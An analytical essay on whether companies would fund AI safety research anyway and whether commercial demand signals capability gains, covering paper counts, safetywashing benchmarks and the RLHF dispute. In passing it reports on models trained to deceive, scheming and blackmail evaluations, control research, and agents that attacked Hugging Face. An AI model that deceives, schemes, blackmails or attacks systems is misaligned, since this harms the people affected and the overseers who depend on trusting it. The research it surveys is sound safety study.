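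Companies have almost no commercial reason to study model organisms, such as a small model trained to deceive people so that researchers can check whether standard safety training removes the deception. Headlines about a deceptive model could alarm customers, the results could give regulators a reason to act, and a company that knew how its products might fail could find it harder to defend itself against negligence claims. Companies do have a commercial reason to work on multi-agent safety, since they want AI agents that can deal with one another. But Delaney and colleagues shared Critch's worry that accidents between several systems are hard to blame on any one company.

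Companies publish most where their incentives are strongest, but only roughly. The same people judged the incentives and sorted the papers, so this pattern is weaker evidence than if the judges hadn't seen the counts. Honest AI doesn't fit the pattern. Delaney and colleagues thought that progress there would be "extremely valuable to AI companies", yet they found only three papers on it. Either the companies were doing little of this research despite badly wanting it, or they were doing it in private.

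### What a count of papers leaves out

That ambiguity affects the whole table, because the method can't detect unpublished research. The undercount probably also differs between research areas. Publishing interpretability work does little harm, but a paper on defending a model against attack may help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues warned that robustness may be less neglected than its 10 papers suggest.

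The search missed published work too. The first version of the report covered 61 papers, and the total rose to 80 after Delaney and colleagues corrected an error in their code. In a post on the report, Stein-Perlman (2024) objected that counting papers ignores their quality. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated in the comments that the data missed about half of the company's output in that field. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no search terms in their titles and no link from the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. The data included Anthropic's regular research updates because Anthropic labelled them a paper on its website.

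So the gap between 24% and 13% may not mean much, but the gap between 31 papers and none probably does. Even a count of zero doesn't necessarily mean that companies did no related work. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems and had published tests of cooperation between AI systems, but none of those tests met the criteria.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, made a broader count that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of incentives. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation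 and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers used any of these words. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the universities' figure was just 6%, so a lack of commercial interest can't be the only reason these subjects get little attention.

After dividing credit for joint papers, universities had published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall. They led by 53 to 8 on misinformation, but only by 28 to 24 on accuracy, which covers false statements and coding errors. Companies therefore devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. The numbers are small and come from keyword searches, but they are what one would expect if companies mostly study the failures their customers complain about.

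### How the forecasts have fared

A direct test of the 2024 forecasts would repeat the count for the same companies and areas. The later surveys measure other things, but they are good enough to judge some of the forecasts.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, is the most detailed source. Its reviewers went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and sorted about 800 links by research agenda. They spent only about two hours on each entry and mostly didn't separate company work from other work within an agenda. One reader found that three outputs in one section had invented titles, so the smaller totals are approximate.

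Company research on **safety by design** has probably stayed low, as forecast. The reviewers list five outputs, from companies or anyone else, on AI with mathematical guarantees, and two on powerful AI that only models the world and doesn't act in it. Even if companies had produced all seven, that would be a small effort. The main funding Delaney and colleagues mentioned for guaranteed-safe AI was £59 million from a UK government agency.

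It is unclear how much multi-agent safety research companies do. The reviewers list 24 outputs on aligning several AI systems at once, half theory and half practical tools, but companies may have written many or few of them. The reason to expect little research from companies was that nobody would know whom to blame for an accident. That reason looks weaker since July 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI.

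The forecast about **model organisms** is the shakiest of the three. By 2025 researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more generally, which they called *emergent misalignment*. A model trained this way is effectively a model organism. The reviewers count 17 outputs on the effect and describe a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work." Delaney and colleagues had also made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, so the forecast already allowed for one of the three companies to ignore its incentives.

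Of the areas where they expected some growth, control has grown the most. They knew of only one paper that used the term, and it was written by researchers outside the companies. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on control and reports that Google DeepMind had a "Loss of Control" team that worked on it. Honesty and power-seeking also seem to be getting more attention, since the review lists 13 outputs on tests for deception and seven on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply. Its list for OpenAI includes the results of a pilot exercise on evaluating alignment that OpenAI ran with Anthropic.

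Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control research if outsiders first showed that it was promising. If that is what happened, the companies' present work doesn't prove that the outside work was redundant, because they might not have started without it. A funder in 2026 who sees a control team at Google DeepMind can reasonably doubt whether the next control project needs a grant, but would be wrong to conclude that the first one didn't need one.

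Evidence on the companies' overall effort is weaker. The anonymous blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share classified as safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The blogger acknowledges that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before and posting more about its products. Titles also give limited information about whether the work is safety research.

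### Why useful research goes undone

A company can want a result and still not pay for it because it can't keep the benefit to itself. If Anthropic spends $5 million on a better way to detect deception and publishes it, OpenAI can use the method for free. Each company would like the method to exist but would rather another company paid for it. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its result secret, but then no one else can use it. Delaney and colleagues mention this problem as a reason to withhold research that makes systems both safer and more capable, the kind for which commercial demand ought to be strongest.

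Companies also lack the staff to do all the safety research they would value. In a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the number of people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight." *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on one agenda, improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs in training, and says that most of the industry funds it. The two figures are hard to compare because people disagree about whether those 500, who make chatbots helpful and polite, count as safety staff. If a company has ten worthwhile safety projects and people for four, it will tend to choose the four that improve the next release and leave the other six undone, even if it would like the results.

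Product schedules also discourage long-term safety research. Work on safety by design might take a decade, while a new model comes out every few months. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* describe Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as overtaking one another throughout the year. Amid that competition, even a manager who believes in long-term research may find it hard to spare anyone for it.

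A company may sometimes prefer not to know what safety research would find. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of how people use AI products could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which companies don't want to publicize, and that withholding the records is a rational response to the risk of lawsuits. Companies therefore have the least reason to study these harms in public, although they have the best data on them. Commercial incentives discourage this research even though a safer product would presumably benefit the company in the long run.

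Funders will find it hardest to spot a gap when a company does the research, but in a version that satisfies customers and misses the safety aim. For example, chatbots often agree with opinions the user has just expressed. A company that measures success by how much people enjoy the chatbot has weak reasons to fix this, and may make it worse. Strauss and colleagues complain that alignment research has overlooked side effects of this kind. Because the company's work is still classed as alignment research in the most popular area, a proposal to reduce flattery would look redundant to anyone who had read only the area's name.

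### Why companies do research that nobody pays for

Companies have also done safety research that had no obvious market. Anthropic, for example, contributed a good deal to interpretability and model organisms. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of all three companies they studied. They left this motive out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which research areas it would favour, and because they thought companies might care more about profit as the stakes grew.

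AI companies that sell broadly similar products differ widely in how they handle safety, which suggests that the market isn't the only influence on them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies using evidence up to early June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.33. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The grades are opinions and cover governance and transparency as well as research, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by customer demand alone. Laws also differ between countries, but that doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since it is based in the European Union, a leader in regulating AI safety.

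Hiring can give companies a commercial incentive to act on their researchers' values. A company that wants the best researchers may have to let them work on what they care about, and some of them care about preventing catastrophes. Stein-Perlman, in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, remarks that the value of a company's safety output is mostly a sign of whether good researchers want to work there. So a company may pay for research that its customers don't value in order to attract and keep staff who care about it.

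Funders can't rely on companies' values to last, however. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approach dangerous thresholds, some citing what competitors do. Keeping a pledge to pause costs far more than funding a research team, so this doesn't prove the teams are at risk. But it suggests that companies can abandon a commitment when it threatens their competitive position, and a funder who turned down a project in 2023 because Anthropic's founders cared about it was betting that Anthropic wouldn't do this.

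A funder who relies on demand alone can therefore misjudge whether a company will do the research. The company may leave research undone even if it wants it, and a few determined employees may already be doing research that the company has no commercial reason to want.

### Four meanings of "would do it anyway"

Much of the disagreement about redundancy comes from people meaning different things when they say a company will do the research. They might mean that it will do the research at some point, in time, well enough, or in public, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

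The claim that companies will eventually do the research is the easiest to believe. Nearly anything that makes AI more reliable will attract some company at some point, and Delaney and colleagues found no strong reason for companies to avoid even control research. But this claim is also the least useful to a funder, because the research could come too late to prevent a disaster.

Doing the research *in time* is more demanding, because companies often respond to problems after they appear. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to study power-seeking more once their systems began to show it. That may be soon enough if the first cases are mild. But if a system that can seek power can also hide that it is doing so, the incentive may come too late to help.

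Whether companies do this research to the needed quality is the hardest part to check. Stein-Perlman planned to have researchers score the papers on his list so that he could compare companies, but gave up largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot check in which one coder found no independent verification in any of ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF. A check this small is weak evidence about the field, and it wasn't limited to company papers, but it does cover the areas that companies favour. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel worried that the industry relies too heavily on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, when "detection is not prevention." If they are right, a company could do plenty of good interpretability research and still leave the problem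 unsolved.

Publication matters because outsiders can't check, build on or install work they never see, so a result that one company keeps to itself protects only that company's users. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research publications fell between 2023 and 2024 across the institutions they followed. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, where competition may be part of the reason. The blogger who counted titles says safety researchers there have reported more difficulty getting permission to publish. That is hearsay, but it fits a wider trend, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

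A funder can estimate the displacement share by putting a number on each of the four claims and multiplying them. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that a company would build a tool to detect deception. The tool matters for 36 months and the company would finish nine months after the grantee, so its version would be available for three-quarters of that time. It would be 80% as good, and the company would keep it private, so it would protect only the 40% of users who are on the company's products. The displacement share is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.22. More than three-quarters of the grant's benefit is therefore additional, even though the funder was nearly certain that the company would do the work. If the company published its tool and rivals installed it, the last factor would be 1 and the share would rise to 0.54.

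Simple multiplication can mislead, because an evaluation that is 80% as rigorous may be worthless if the missing 20% would have caught the dangerous model, and may be harmful if people trust it. The result also covers only the benefit. The harm from the capability externality needs its own estimate, which depends on whether the things companies pay for speed up AI.

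## Does commercial value show that research speeds up AI capabilities?

Safety research can be worth money to a company because it makes models more capable in general, makes a product good enough to sell, or satisfies someone who could block a sale. All of these could speed up AI, but some would do so less directly and less reliably than others.

### From commercial value to faster AI

Safety research can speed up AI capabilities most directly by improving a model's general ability. Suppose researchers train a model to check its own reasoning so that people can rely on its answers. If the checking also makes the model better at mathematics, programming and planning, a company that adopts the method immediately has a stronger model, which it can use to help build the next one. If the researchers publish, its rivals can adopt the method too.

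Other research makes people willing to buy a model without changing what the model can do. Stopping a chatbot from insulting customers may teach it nothing new, but more businesses will then put it on their websites. The company earns more, shows its sales to investors, raises money, buys more computing power and trains a larger model. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's statement that a $10 billion investment from Microsoft would help it develop AI that is "increasingly safe, useful, and powerful." This chain can break at any step, for example if the company spends the extra income on advertising.

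Regulators, insurers and large customers can also delay or block a company's sales. Suppose a hospital and its insurer both require a tester to show that an AI system doesn't leak patients' details before the system can summarise medical records. Research that makes the test cheaper lets the company make the sale sooner, and it can then spend the income on larger models. But research on testing can also slow a company down, because a better test may find leaks that the old one missed.

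Sales and approval can do harm even if they never lead to a more capable model. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, shares Critch's worry that safety research encourages companies to deploy AI, and adds that if safety is very hard, a system that looks safe when it is deployed probably isn't. The writer thinks the danger is smaller if failures get worse gradually, since people can then learn from the early ones. A funder can accept this argument about releasing systems too soon without believing that the research speeds up capabilities.

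### What a price reveals

The price a company pays for research is better evidence that the research helps it win customers or a licence to operate than that it makes AI more capable in general. Managers pay for gains that their own company can collect. They have little reason to pay for capability gains that rivals will get for free, so the price leaves out much of the research's effect on AI as a whole. If the company can keep the method secret, the price will include more of the capability gain, but it still won't show how much of the money is for capability and how much is for sales.

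Commercial demand is still some evidence of a capability externality, since companies want more able models. The evidence is weaker the more often companies would also pay for safety research that doesn't raise general ability. Suppose a funder thinks that a fifth of the proposals she receives would noticeably raise general ability, and that companies would pay for 90% of those. If companies would also pay for 45% of the rest, learning that a company wants a proposal raises the chance that it would noticeably raise general ability from 20% to about 33%. If companies would pay for only 9% of the rest, the chance rises to about 71%. A funder who treats demand as proof of harm is assuming that companies buy hardly any safety research to help with sales or approval.

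### The 2022 test

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by measuring a method's effect on general ability directly, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022. They first measure how much the method improves a safety score, such as how often a model withstands an attack. They also measure its effect on stand-ins for general ability, such as scores in Atari video games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method passes if it improves safety by more than the gain in ability alone would.

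Their example is anomaly detection, or spotting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Ordinary image classifiers get better at this as they become more accurate, so a better detection score alone doesn't show progress on safety. Suppose that across ordinary models each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection only matches this trend, while one that adds two points of detection and no accuracy makes the model safer than it would have been by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted detection against accuracy for real models and found that researchers can improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

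The test doesn't require knowing who would buy the method, but it can miss some ways that research speeds up AI. A method that makes a chatbot more polite could double its sales without changing any general score, so the test would not detect the effect of the extra revenue. It could also miss an idea that doesn't improve today's models but leads to a better way of training future ones.

Benchmark scores are less reliable than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a system's performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and prompts, and that many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks used to grade them. Most developers don't track or disclose this overlap. A small change in a general score may therefore come from the way researchers ran the test.

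### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined how far a model's score on a safety benchmark simply reflects its general ability. They define *safetywashing* as presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They suggest that researchers may do this to win over grantmakers, and companies may do it for their image.

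They ran 27 base models and 26 chat models, which are further trained to hold conversations, through twelve tests of general ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a standard statistical method to find the single scale along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they compared how the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

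| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with general ability, chat models |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answers that people like (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| Calibration, by the Brier score | 96% |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | 20% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −37% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −28% to −43% |
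| Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For calibration, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of the capability score. The two calibration figures differ because they use different measures. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate model does better on it even if it is no better at judging its own confidence.

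They used the average correlation among the general ability tests, 67.5%, as a reference point for a high correlation, and treated anything below 40% as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability.

Commercial interest doesn't predict these results well. Companies want users to like their chatbots' answers, and benchmarks that measure this correlate strongly with general ability. Companies also want chatbots that resist jailbreaks, but the more capable models were slightly worse at it. This comparison is rough because Ren and colleagues didn't measure what companies would pay for. Still, it shows that two properties companies want can have opposite relationships with general ability.

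A high correlation also doesn't show that safety research causes a capability externality. It shows that more capable models score better on a benchmark, but a funder worried about harm needs to know whether work on the benchmark makes models more capable. An earlier post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* treats these questions separately. For each research area, one section covers how much general progress would help with the problem, and another covers how much progress on the problem would add to general ability. On moral decision-making, for instance, Hendrycks and his co-author expected better models to help, but thought researchers could easily avoid making models more capable, provided they didn't train on users' preferences about ordinary tasks.

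Ren and colleagues do give a reason to expect the benchmark to affect the research. If a safety score rises with general ability, the easiest way to raise it may be to build a bigger model. Comparing methods on the same model would avoid this, but they don't trust researchers to keep doing so. Work on robustness to corrupted images started with measures that controlled for general ability and later moved away from them. The 2022 test depends on researchers keeping such controls.

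In a web forum summary of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) recommend leaving safety problems that are highly correlated with AI capabilities to capability researchers, mostly on the grounds that these problems will shrink as models improve, making separate funding redundant.

A reader of that summary, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strong negative figure for weapons knowledge would turn positive. adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency and anomaly detection, which had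 no well-established benchmarks, so their figures can't settle arguments about interpretability.

### What later studies found

The largest follow-up partly confirms the 2024 results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The exceptions were tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, which general ability can't explain.

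Desai and colleagues also sorted benchmarks by whether they use a language model as the judge. Sharing a type of scoring predicted that benchmarks would rank models similarly, but sharing a subject did not. Some of the correlations in the 2024 study may therefore come from how people build benchmarks. They can't all come from that, because one of the tests of how well people like a model's answers used language models as judges and still correlated at 79% with a capability score based on questions with fixed answers.

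Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether the pattern holds for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The result depended on the measure and on the models. On a benchmark in which a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, one overall score had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of harmless actions that the model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but 0.16 across all 20.

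Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models behaved worse in the original group of 21, with a correlation of −0.44, but this shrank to −0.16 when the group grew to 40. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in the larger group. The margins of error are wide enough that neither change may be real. Still, the jailbreak correlations are higher than those from 2024, as we would expect from shash42's objection if developers have since put more safety work into their better models. This is only weak evidence, because the studies used different attacks and models.

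A method that makes an agent worse at everything may also look like progress on safety scores. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 of 40 benchmarks for agents measure safety alone. The second step of the 2022 test would expose such a method, and so would a company's refusal to buy it. Funders therefore have reason to find out why nobody wants the work before counting a lack of commercial demand in a proposal's favour.

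### Four combinations

If demand and capability externality can vary separately, there should be research in all four combinations of high and low. The table counts only effects on general ability that don't depend on extra revenue.

| | Larger capability externality | Little capability externality |
|---|---|---|
| Strong commercial demand | Training from human feedback (contested) | Abuse detection (contested) |
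| Little commercial demand at first | Basic research on how networks learn (contested) | Treaty verification (mostly agreed) |

Training from human feedback is the best example for the argument that commercial demand signals harm because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out, users prefer smarter models. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a post from the company AE Studio, quotes a 2022 claim by Anthropic that its alignment methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models." The post also lists ten recent papers in which methods framed as safety measures improved performance. AE Studio chose these papers to show that safety can pay, so the list isn't evidence of how common such improvements are. People also disagree about how much training from human feedback advanced AI, and it may mostly have made existing abilities easier to use.

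Companies want abuse detection for different reasons. A company might run a separate program that flags chatbot conversations in which somebody seems to be planning a fraud. The company avoids lawsuits and bad publicity, and may find it easier to satisfy regulators. The chatbot itself doesn't change, so its general scores don't either. The placement is contested because a program that understands fraud well has to understand language well, and research on such programs might yield ideas that improve other models. Anyone who counts the effect of extra revenue will also want to move abuse detection to the left.

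Basic research on how networks learn could speed up AI capabilities even if it has little commercial value at first. Suppose a university group works out why a network suddenly picks up some skills late in training. No customer will pay for the explanation, and a company's competitors could read it for free. A few years later, developers may use the theory to choose better training data and get more from the same computing budget. Funders following the commercial-demand rule would favour this project, and it might also pass the 2022 test, since at first there is no method to run. Critics could object that most theories never have such an effect, or that companies already pay for some research of this kind, as the number of interpretability papers from Anthropic suggests.

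Treaty verification means checking that countries or companies keep to an agreed limit on AI, for example by confirming how much computing a data centre has done without exposing its owner's secrets. A company has little to gain from a tool that helps others enforce a limit on it, and the tool doesn't make any model smarter. Cloud companies might sell some of the same technology to customers who want proof of how their data was handled, which would raise demand but probably not the capability externality. Hendrycks and his co-author describe another candidate for this cell, research that makes models averse to gaining power. They expected it to reduce general ability somewhat because it limits a model's options, and they noted the objection that it could make models less valuable commercially, especially in war.

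On the question of harm, then, the rule would wrongly turn away abuse detection and might wrongly approve basic research.

### Does everything that sells speed up AI?

A defender of the rule can reply that the table leaves out the most important effect. AI companies spend revenue on scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. Anything that sells therefore contributes to scaling, including abuse detection. The link between scaling and capabilities is well supported, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 96.5% between the computing power used to train a base model and its capability score. On this view, a sale is evidence of harm regardless of how the research itself affects general ability.

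This argument also covers a company's accountants, its payment system and the decoration of its offices, all of which help it earn money. What matters for a funder is how large the effect is, and a rough calculation helps. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on training, and that its revenue grows by a factor of g every year. If a method accounts for a share r of revenue, then without the method the company would reach any given training budget later, by

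delay in years = −ln(1 − r) ÷ ln(g).

If revenue triples every year (g = 3), a method that accounts for 1% of revenue brings each new model forward by about three days. A method that accounts for 10% brings it forward by about five weeks, and one that accounts for 30% by about four months. Slower growth makes the speedup larger. If revenue only doubled each year, the 1% method would bring each model forward by about five days.

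Most individual safety projects presumably belong near the bottom of this range or below it, because an AI company's income depends on its models, computing power, prices and sales staff, and any one grant improves a small part of the product. Some of the extra revenue may also come from customers who would otherwise have bought from another AI company, and that part adds little to what the industry as a whole can spend.

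The calculation may understate the effect, because companies also spend investors' money, and investors respond to expected earnings. The first method to make a chatbot presentable could convince investors that the whole business will work, and so attract far more money than the method earns in its first year. This is plausible for a breakthrough, but much less so for the fifth improvement to a fraud detector.

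The share r is also hard to estimate because the parts of a product depend on one another. A company might lose nearly all its business customers if it removed politeness training from its chatbot, but it would also lose them if it removed the computers that run it. If we credit each part with the revenue that would be lost without it, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

Comparing a method with its best substitute gives a more useful estimate of its commercial value. If a company earns $100 million with a new fraud detector and would earn $98 million with its existing one, the new detector accounts for 2% of revenue, even if the company couldn't operate without any detector. Outsiders rarely have either figure. The company can test how customers respond to the new detector, but it can't test how much money it would have raised from investors without it.

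Training from human feedback has the strongest case for a large counterfactual impact. AE Studio writes that nearly all leading companies use it because they need it to compete, which suggests that the best substitute at the time was much worse.

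## What does the dispute over training from human feedback show?

Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on training language models from human feedback, which he began as safety research. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. People who worry about capability externalities seldom estimate their size, but Christiano and Habryka both did, so we can see which assumptions cause their disagreement.

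### From safety project to product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. People choose the answers they prefer from several the model gives to the same prompt. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model can score any number of answers, people need to judge only a small sample.

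The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate good answers. People can write those answers or pick them from the model's own output.

Christiano first wrote about learning from human feedback in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action is good and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to work on fixes, such as AI assistants that help people judge. But most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked.

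Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered testing the idea with feedback from a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. The project went surprisingly well, but a first attempt with a language model that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of its members, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it, and in early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions.

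*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon afterwards by an enthusiastic researcher, predicted that people who cared only about capabilities would be interested too. OpenAI's model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had performed as well as one with 175 billion. This suggests that RLHF could make a model of a given size far more useful to customers. It doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one, because the comparison relied on people's preferences, which RLHF trains for. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022.

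### Christiano's defence

Christiano thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until someone had put the basic solution, RLHF, into practice. He expected few people to listen to warnings about how RLHF might fail if nobody had built it. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, build on RLHF because they also need a model to learn from an expensive judge. He also thought people who had made one alignment method work in a real system would be better prepared to do the same with another.

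On harm, he argued first that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now," because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had other quick fixes for obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it. On this view, RLHF's total effect on AI companies' income could grow large while the part that depended on his team stayed small.

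He also argued that safety research should generally have small side effects, because safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many people are working at once. He acknowledged that particular cases could be exceptions.

Finally, he doubted that holding RLHF back would gain much useful time. If companies spent less on AI for a while because their products were poor, they could catch up quickly later. He would rather developers were already spending $10 billion on a training run when AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, because spending only $1 billion leaves more room for a sudden jump. This argument relies on his belief that most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. Someone who expects governments to use the extra years to agree on limits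 would value the delay more.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI progress, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called these estimates wild guesses, and they cover his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF.

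### Habryka's estimate

Habryka thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, since he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also argued that nobody else would soon have done the same. He said that a year and a half had passed between the two releases (it was closer to two and a half) and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

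Christiano answered that OpenAI's models had improved a good deal between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he found the $10 billion figure implausible. Many other things had affected AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, and decisions by Google's leaders. He argued that if each got credit on this scale, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

He later corrected part of this argument. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of independent variations add up (100 × 10² = 100²). Another commenter also pointed out that counterfactual impacts needn't sum to the total effect. If a company would never have existed without both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual impact is the entire company.

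The disagreement was also partly about what to count as AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, most of it inside large companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total could swing by about half from year to year and that about half the swing depended on products. By that estimate, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. With the total defined so broadly, Christiano was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. A third commenter thought the total was inflated, because $50 billion at each of four big companies could pay for about 55,000 people per company, and each company's entire workforce was only 100,000 to 200,000. If the total were smaller, an increase of $10 billion would be a larger share of it but also harder to believe.

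| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | Probably 2–5%, on Habryka's broad definition | About $10 billion |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | Small | At least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, by the time it mattered commercially | Doubtful |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. His overall estimate for ChatGPT's release was one to four weeks. Habryka thought that much of the extra money would go more directly toward AI with general human-level abilities, and so would speed it up three to five times as much as other AI investment. That multiplier turns Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate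 comes from his view that the extra investment would probably last, and from the less likely possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

Shortly afterwards, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. The user figures measure the product's success but can't establish whether RLHF was the reason for it.

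Both ranges describe ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF depends on its share of ChatGPT's impact. If that share is at least half, Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but if he thought the share was a tenth, his figures would imply one to three days. Their estimates differ by a factor of four to eight for ChatGPT and, under these assumptions, by a factor of 20 to 40 for RLHF. So the larger part of the dispute is over how well OpenAI could have done without RLHF.

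### Could supervised fine-tuning have replaced it?

Christiano thought the public would have responded similarly if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT took off because ordinary people could easily use it and hadn't realised how good language models had become. They would have found out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

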